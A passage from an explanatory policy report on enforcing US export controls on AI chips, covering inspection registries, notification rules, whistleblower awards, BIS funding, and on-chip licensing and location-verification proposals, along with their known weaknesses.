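If 10,000 out of a million chips were missing, about 229 random inspections, or ln(0.1) / ln(0.99), would give a 90 percent chance of discovering at least one missing chip. Repeating this every six months takes about 460 inspections a year, which Fist and Grunewald rounded to one for every 2,000 chips. They thought roughly a million controlled chips had already been exported.

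The full programme would cost an estimated $11 million a year. Of that, $9.9 million would pay for 33 staff, three at a central office and one at each of 30 other offices. Scanners and cameras would cost $120,000 a year, and a stock of spare chips to lend to owners would cost $800,000. The 500 inspections, at $200 each, would add $100,000. A pilot that used some of BIS's existing end-use checks might cost less than $1 million.

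The registry was one of four recommendations. Another was a special licence for large orders. BIS would normally grant it if the exporter visited the buyer, had staff in the United States approve the sale and made the buyer promise to get any necessary licence before reselling. But the value of a visit depends on the visitor's judgement, as the Malaysian case of 2024 showed.

The paper also recommended that nine governments, mostly in Southeast Asia, run their own checks in return for American training and perhaps trade benefits. It proposed that Congress give BIS about $57 million more a year. Of this, $10–12 million would fund the registry, and the rest would modernise enforcement along lines recommended by another Washington think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

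### What random inspections would catch

A registry would probably have exposed smuggling on the scale that Grunewald and Fist later estimated for 2024. If 140,000 registered chips had gone missing and BIS had inspected one chip in 2,000 each year, about 70 inspections would have failed.

The programme's stated goal was much stricter. It was to hold smuggling to tens or hundreds of chips a year, because a laboratory needed thousands to develop a leading model. If 100 chips were missing from a million, 229 inspections would have only a 2 percent chance of finding one. For 90 percent confidence, BIS would need about 23,000 inspections every half year, or 46,000 a year, which exceeded the programme's planned capacity of 30,000.

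BIS could at first afford to expand the inspection programme. At the paper's unit costs, 46,000 inspections would cost roughly $25 million a year. But owners would have to remove nearly 5 percent of their chips from service each year, roughly matching the paper's estimate of how many would break down. The required number of inspections also grows with the stockpile. With ten million chips exported, BIS would need 460,000 inspections a year to detect 100 missing chips, and the programme would cost more than the agency's entire 2024 budget.

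A smaller programme is more useful than these figures suggest, because a diverted chip stays missing and later inspections can still reveal the diversion. If 1,000 chips in a million were gone, 229 inspections every half year would have a 20 percent chance of revealing the diversion in any one half year, but about a 90 percent chance over five years. That could deter a company that hoped to stay in business, though probably not a shell company that expected to last a few months.

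Honest mistakes are the bigger statistical problem. The formula assumes that every owner who still has the chip will produce it on time. If one honest owner in a hundred missed the deadline, a registry with no smuggling would show as many failed inspections as one with 10,000 chips missing from a million. BIS would have to follow up each failure to distinguish missed deadlines from missing chips. The $11 million does not cover those investigations, which would fall to the same few officers.

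### How smugglers might get around it

An inspection of particular chips is much harder to cheat than a tour of a data centre. Dummy servers or a rented room can fool a visitor who counts machines. A smuggler asked for a chip with a given identity number would have only days to retrieve it from China or forge its identity well enough to pass the scanner and the camera. If the 2,400 H100s in the Malaysian case had been in a registry, BIS would have had about a 70 percent chance of asking for at least one of them within a year.

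This works only if the chips are in the registry. Chips sold inside the United States would not be, and surplus from large American orders was already reaching Chinese vendors in 2023. If smugglers carried such chips abroad undeclared, BIS would have no entry to draw for them. Fist and Grunewald also suggested exempting purchases of eight chips or fewer, as long as such purchases remained a small part of the market. Smugglers could have avoided the rule by buying one server at a time.

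Owners could also lie about what had happened to a chip. The authors expected about 5 percent of controlled chips to fail each year, so a cloud front with 8,000 chips could report 400 failures without seeming unusual. If fewer had failed, it could sell the working chips it had reported as failed. BIS could make this harder by asking for the failed chips.

It would be simpler for a shell company to disappear. If it did, the chips would still be in China, but BIS would know which distributor had sold it the chips and could watch or punish that distributor. This might be the registry's most useful result, since distributors are harder to replace than shell companies.

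### From a registry to a notification rule

At the April 2024 hearing, Senator Mitt Romney put a similar idea to Kurland and two officials from other departments. For a few highly sensitive goods, he said, the exporter should have to track where each item had gone, if necessary by stationing its own staff in the country, and pay heavy fines if it could not. He wanted to avoid giving BIS more duties that would require more funding. Kurland said he could not comment on policy, and asked for more analysts, more agents, more officers abroad and better computers.

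Romney's version would put the cost on companies that can easily bear it and already know their customers. But exporters would be reporting on buyers they profit from, and without independent inspections BIS would have to trust those reports.

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' report on BIS, published that December, concentrated on exporters' incentives and did not take up the idea of a registry. It recommended larger fines, charges against companies that ignored warning signs, compulsory standards for compliance programmes and regular outside reviews. It also backed BIS's request for about $75 million more a year and a one-time $100 million for computers. The annual sum alone was about a third more than CNAS had proposed.

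In June 2025 Grunewald and Fist proposed a simpler scheme, which they thought BIS could introduce without new money or new powers. They modelled their draft rule on an existing one for thermal imaging cameras. Anyone who transferred more than 100 controlled items within three months would have to notify BIS if the transfer involved a foreign owner or location. The previous owner would email a spreadsheet listing the serial numbers, the new owner and the new address by the end of the following month.

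This rule would give BIS much of the registry's data but not its random inspections. A smuggler would not report the final transfer to China. The rule would still be useful against distributors, who would have to name their customers or commit a violation by not reporting them. BIS could then compare those names with its other information. Grunewald and Fist now thought manual inspections were too easy to fool, and hoped that the chips themselves could be used to verify their location instead.

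The threshold is a weakness. A distributor supplying three shell companies, as in the 2023 model, would sell them a total of only 75 chips a quarter, which is below the threshold unless its other sales abroad also counted. The draft also refers to "items" in an export category that includes whole computers, so a server with eight chips might count as only one item.

### Paying insiders to talk

An employee of a server maker or distributor may know about a suspicious order long before BIS does. A bipartisan Senate bill of April 2025 would pay such people for information that led to a penalty, using money from the penalties. It is modelled on the whistleblower programme of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, which pays 10 to 30 percent of the sums it collects and has awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people. Grunewald and Fist supported the bill. They also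 wanted Congress to let private individuals sue violators on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds, as the law already allows in cases of fraud against the government.

An illegal order worth $120 million could bring a civil fine of up to $240 million, and so an award of $24 million to $72 million. Foreigners would be eligible under the proposal, which matters because most diversion happens abroad. But the government can pay an award only from a fine it collects. The scheme would therefore work best against established companies, since an insider at a shell company with no assets would have little to gain.

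### What Congress paid for

CNAS had wanted its $57 million increase in fiscal year 2025, but BIS's budget did not rise that year. For 2026, the Trump administration requested a little over $300 million. A House committee proposed $303 million (Export Compliance Daily, *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS*, 2025), while the Senate's version was $211 million (Export Compliance Daily, *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version*, 2025). The final act, which President Trump signed in January 2026, provided $235 million. That was $44 million more than the year before, or about three-quarters of the increase CNAS had wanted for fiscal year 2025.

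The administration then requested $450 million for 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). Nearly $152 million of this would pay for 290 more enforcement agents and 23 support staff, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Kurland put the staff at 200 agents and analysts in 2024, so the request would more than double it.

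The House bill matches the request, and the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* lists $414.2 million. The Senate committee was still drafting its bill in mid-November 2026. In September, Congress passed a stopgap to fund the government until 11 December, according to Smith's *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President* (2026).

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Congress that the new agents would bring in far more in fines than they cost. Grunewald and Fist had made the same argument in 2025, calculating that penalties on about 2,100 smuggled H100s a year would cover the funding increase then under discussion. The Seagate fine alone exceeded the agency's annual budget, but Seagate was a large American company that could pay. BIS had also promised larger fines in January 2024, and by that December it had announced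 none.

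## Could the chips themselves help enforce the rules?

More inspectors would achieve little if smugglers could fool them. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants set up dummy servers with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers after sending the real ones to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection, according to Avellar and Grunewald's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). A dummy server could not pass a check that requires answering a message with a secret key that exists only inside the real chip.

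*Secure, Governable Chips* (CNAS, 2024), by Aarne, Fist and Withers, proposed using on-chip governance mechanisms to enforce export controls. These are security features in a chip or its firmware that help enforce or verify a rule.

### A chip that needs a licence to run

The core of the proposed design is a security module, a small separate processor that performs two checks before the rest of the chip can work. First, it confirms that the firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip, is genuine and up to date. It rejects old versions because an owner could otherwise reinstall one with a known flaw. Then, where the rules require it, the module looks for an operating licence, a digital key that the manufacturer or a regulator issues for that chip and renews periodically. If the firmware is out of date or the licence has expired, the module blocks the chip.

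If the 2,400 H100s in the Malaysian case had contained such a module, they would still have worked in China at first. But once somebody noticed they were missing, the manufacturer could have refused to renew their licences. The buyer would have paid $120 million for a few months of computing, or less if the licences were shorter. The drawback of short licences is that an honest owner's data centre would stop if a renewal failed.

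The design also includes remote attestation, which lets an outsider verify selected facts about a chip, such as which firmware it is running or how much computation a training run used. It relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed part of the processor whose contents even the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter. The TEE can report these facts and sign the report with the chip's secret key. The outsider can check the signature without seeing the owner's code or data.

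Many of the features that chips would need to help enforce the rules already exist. Apple uses similar features to keep unauthorised apps off iPhones, Google uses them to check that nobody has compromised its servers, and some video games require them to prevent cheating. Intel and IBM sell hardware with functions that customers pay to unlock. But companies rarely design such features to withstand laboratory attacks by a rich and determined owner.

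### How much tampering a chip must withstand

How secure a chip needs to be depends on its owner, so Aarne, Fist and Withers considered three settings. In a minimally adversarial setting, the owner has little reason to attack the chip. In a covertly adversarial setting, the owner might cheat but needs to avoid detection. An example is a Malaysian data centre that wants to keep buying from Nvidia. In an openly adversarial setting, the owner, such as a Chinese laboratory with a stock of smuggled chips, does not care about being detected.

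Tamper-evident hardware suits the covert case because any attempt to open it leaves a permanent mark, which deters an owner who expects occasional inspections. Tamper-proof hardware would stop the attack itself, for example by erasing its keys when someone broke the housing, so it would need fewer inspections or none. Only tamper-proof hardware can stop smuggled chips from working in Shenzhen, because American inspectors will not go there to check for marks.

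The researchers proposed starting with a simple licence in the firmware of chips going to high-risk countries, then making the next chips tamper-evident and working towards tamper-proof ones. They estimated that leading chip firms could achieve adequate hardware security in 18 months to four years. Had the firms started immediately, they would have finished between July 2025 and January 2028.

Later work suggests that even the first stage is difficult. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that the H100 appears to block reinstalling old firmware, but concludes that this protection is probably too weak and that new chips could be necessary. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) still lists strong protection against tampering, potentially by states, as an open problem.

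Relying on one security module also gives an attacker a single target. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes scattering thousands of small security blocks among the chip's computing circuits. Each would disable its own part of the chip unless it had recently received authorisation. Petrie prefers expiring permission to an "off" signal because an owner can shield a chip from any signal. The design has to be built into new chips, so it cannot help with those already sold.

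### Market access in return for security

Chip firms have little commercial reason to develop features that restrict their own customers. Aarne, Fist and Withers therefore suggested that the Commerce Department offer access to export markets as an incentive. If a firm installed an agreed set of features, the department could promise not to extend controls to new countries, relax its policy of refusing licences for lower-risk customers in China, or restrict only particular users and uses. They borrowed the idea from advance market commitments, in which a government guarantees a market for a vaccine before anyone has developed it.

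In its October 2023 rule, BIS requested proposals for hardware that could limit the training of large AI models with dangerous capabilities, and said it could exempt chips with that hardware from the controls. Both CNAS papers on hardware cite this request.

The December 2024 rule does not seem to have taken up the idea of exempting secure chips. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), by Fist, Burga and Chilukuri, cited the rule soon afterwards, but only for its memory controls. As evidence that the government might exempt secure chips, the paper still relied on the request from 2023. It also cited a Senate committee's July 2024 instruction that the Commerce Department report on whether on-chip enforcement was feasible.

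### From licences to location

The December paper, which calls the features "hardware-enabled mechanisms", largely summarizes the earlier report, but it describes the options more concretely and changes their order of priority. It recommends starting with location verification, which lets a chip's owner prove roughly where the chip is, because this seemed possible immediately. Operating licences would come later.

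The licence the paper proposes can cover a fixed amount of computing instead of a period of time. A meter on the chip counts operations, and the chip slows down or stops once it has used up its allowance. The owner doesn't need a permanent connection to the issuer and knows in advance how much computing the licence covers.

Another option, "bandwidth bottlenecking", comes closest to what BIS had requested. It lets a chip exchange data at high speed with only a limited number of others. Each chip could hold a list of approved chips and slow or refuse connections to the rest, or the chips could count the devices on their network and throttle themselves if the count exceeds a maximum. A buyer could then use the chips for ordinary work but not combine thousands of them to train a leading model. Developers may learn to train models over slower connections, so Fist, Burga and Chilukuri wanted exporters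 to be able to update the limits after sale.

They also made the offer to chip firms more specific and added a threat. BIS then normally approved licences for countries such as Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates. Under the proposal, it would keep approving them for chips with secure location verification but would normally refuse them for chips without it. The researchers did not insist on a particular technical design, and admitted that some of the mechanisms they favoured might be ineffective or counterproductive.

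### How signal delay shows where a chip is not

Asher Brass and Onni Aarne had studied location verification earlier in 2024, in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs it with its secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long this took. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond and must cover the distance twice. If the reply takes *t* milliseconds, the distance *d* to the chip in kilometres is at most

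*d* ≤ 200 × *t* / 2 = 100*t*

Shenzhen is some 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there would take at least about 26 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore. A reply within 10 milliseconds would show that the chip is within 1,000 km of Singapore and therefore not in Shenzhen. The Chinese island of Hainan is closer, about 2,000 km from Singapore at its nearest point, so ruling it out as well requires a reply in less than about 20 milliseconds.

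A slow reply does not establish where a chip is. A chip that takes 40 milliseconds to reply may be in Shenzhen, or in Kuala Lumpur behind a congested network. An owner can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer than physics allows. Avellar and Grunewald warn that smugglers could shorten delays with private fibre lines. This would deceive a system that estimated locations from typical internet speeds, but not one that used the minimum possible delay over fibre.

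Radio is a possible exception, because its signals travel through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond. A chain of radio links could in principle reduce the minimum response time for a chip in Shenzhen to about 17 milliseconds. A regulator could adopt that stricter limit, since a chip in Kuala Lumpur could respond in as little as 3 milliseconds.

The margin for error is much smaller close to China. Hanoi is roughly 140 km from the Chinese border, so a chip there would have to answer a server in the same city within about 1.4 milliseconds, including the time it takes to sign the reply. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend dense networks of servers near high-risk countries. They also note that the method works only once someone has installed the chip and connected it to a network, so it cannot detect diversion in transit.

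Location verification would be cheap by the industry's standards. Developing the firmware would cost less than $1 million, about the price of three or four smuggled eight-chip servers in 2024. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites an IAPS estimate that verification would require 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

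Sources disagree more about how long this would take. Transformer reports an IAPS estimate of as little as six months, but also an objection that major changes to a chip's architecture usually take two to three years. James Petrie replied that Nvidia's chips already contain the necessary key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates the method as highly feasible but estimates that it would take two to four years. A rudimentary version has already worked on H100s, so the longer estimates are more plausible for a version that can resist determined attempts to cheat.

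### What happens if someone copies the key

The method assumes that the secret key never leaves the chip. Suppose a smuggler moves a chip from Malaysia to Shenzhen and leaves an ordinary computer in its place. Without the key, that computer would have to forward every message to Shenzhen, and the extra distance would lengthen the delay. If it had a copy of the key, it could answer at once and the chip would still seem to be in Malaysia.

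Nvidia has said that the H100's security is not designed to protect against sophisticated physical attacks, according to Fist, Burga and Chilukuri. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) warn that attackers might extract keys with focused ion beams or laser microscopes. Each chip has its own key, so a smuggler would have to repeat the attack for every chip and risk destroying some of them. That might make physical attacks too expensive at scale, but a software flaw that exposed the keys of many chips at once would be far more serious.

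Tee and Happel tried to identify chips without keys, using tiny manufacturing differences. In their test, a chip's many processing units race to read and increase a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed forms a fingerprint. A new starting number produces a new race, so a smuggler can't just replay an old answer. They ran the test ten times with each of two starting numbers on 24 H200s. They matched a single run to the correct chip 98.8 percent of the time, and made no errors when they used the better match from two runs.

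This shows that the chips differ measurably, but the test is still too slow to verify location securely. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, more than a hundred times the minimum delay from Shenzhen. A smuggler who made the calculation 1 percent faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide that delay. The researchers recognise this danger and say they have not yet established whether fingerprints stay the same as chips age, move or change temperature.

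### Back doors, lost sales and distraction

Critics usually compare on-chip enforcement to the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency promoted in the 1990s. It had a back door that let officials read private messages. Both CNAS papers reject such designs. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports location verification, replies that a location check doesn't decrypt anything. It adds that under the bill now before Congress, companies would hold the location data and contact the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

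That answers the fear of eavesdropping well, but it is less convincing for a foreign buyer who does not want an American company to know where its chips are. Operating licences raise a bigger worry. Fist, Burga and Chilukuri say they do not want anyone to be able to shut down chips remotely at will, and that issuing a licence could require the agreement of several governments and companies. But whoever issues licences can still refuse to issue the next one, which is how the system would stop smuggled chips and also why a foreign government might not want to depend on it.

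In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20 chip, citing calls in the US for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors and argued publicly against putting back doors or "kill switches" in any chip. Buyers have no easy way to check such assurances. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, identifies the difficulty of auditing hardware as the biggest problem with using trusted execution environments (TEEs) for verification.

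Distrust could also cost American firms sales if buyers turned to suppliers such as Huawei. Burga replies that smuggling will otherwise lead to wider bans, which would cost more. In rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a 2025 follow-up, Burga points out that BIS had extended its restrictions from China and a few other countries in 2022 to all but 18 countries in 2025. The argument weakened when the Trump administration declined to enforce that expansion, since a firm will value an exemption only if it expects the restriction. The November 2026 licence requirements for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries have strengthened it somewhat.

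The Center for Strategic and International Studies raises a different objection in *Trusted Chips*, whose subtitle warns that the discussion "Risks Distracting from Solving Policy Issues". The paper notes that "trusted" chips have no clear definition, though policymakers have invoked them for purposes as different as defence procurement and trade protection. The CNAS proposals are more specific, but part of the objection still applies. A server can report that a chip has stopped responding, but BIS must still investigate and punish someone, and its record of doing so is poor. The best reply is that location data would show BIS's few officers where to look.

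### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require some means of verifying the location of exported AI chips. CNAS had proposed offering chip firms market access in return for complying, but the bill would simply require them to comply.

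The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill that month and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review, adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

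Nvidia's own products support Foster's account. Avellar and Grunewald report that the company has confirmed it is developing software that estimates a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers, reportedly starting with its Blackwell chips. Nvidia first presented its fleet-management software as optional. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced a requirement for "neoclouds" outside the United States, which are companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. They would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. Tracking is therefore clearly feasible when customers cooperate, but Nvidia has not shown that it would withstand an owner who had extracted the keys.

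Congressional leaders plan to attach the Act to the annual defence bill, along with a bill to ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and another on chipmaking machines. Beijing denounced the package in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes this as the last approval the sponsors needed, but the final text was not yet public on 4 December.

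President Trump would find it hard to veto a bill that also funds the military. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), the head of one advocacy group still put the chance of at least a couple of the chip measures passing at no more than 65 percent.

Even if the Act passes, it might not lead to location verification by signal delay. The version that the House committee passed, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose a requirement and lets it choose among several methods. One is "periodic on-site audits", which need not be random or at short notice. If the department chose scheduled audits, it would rely on the kind of inspection that dummy servers allegedly defeated in the Super Micro case.
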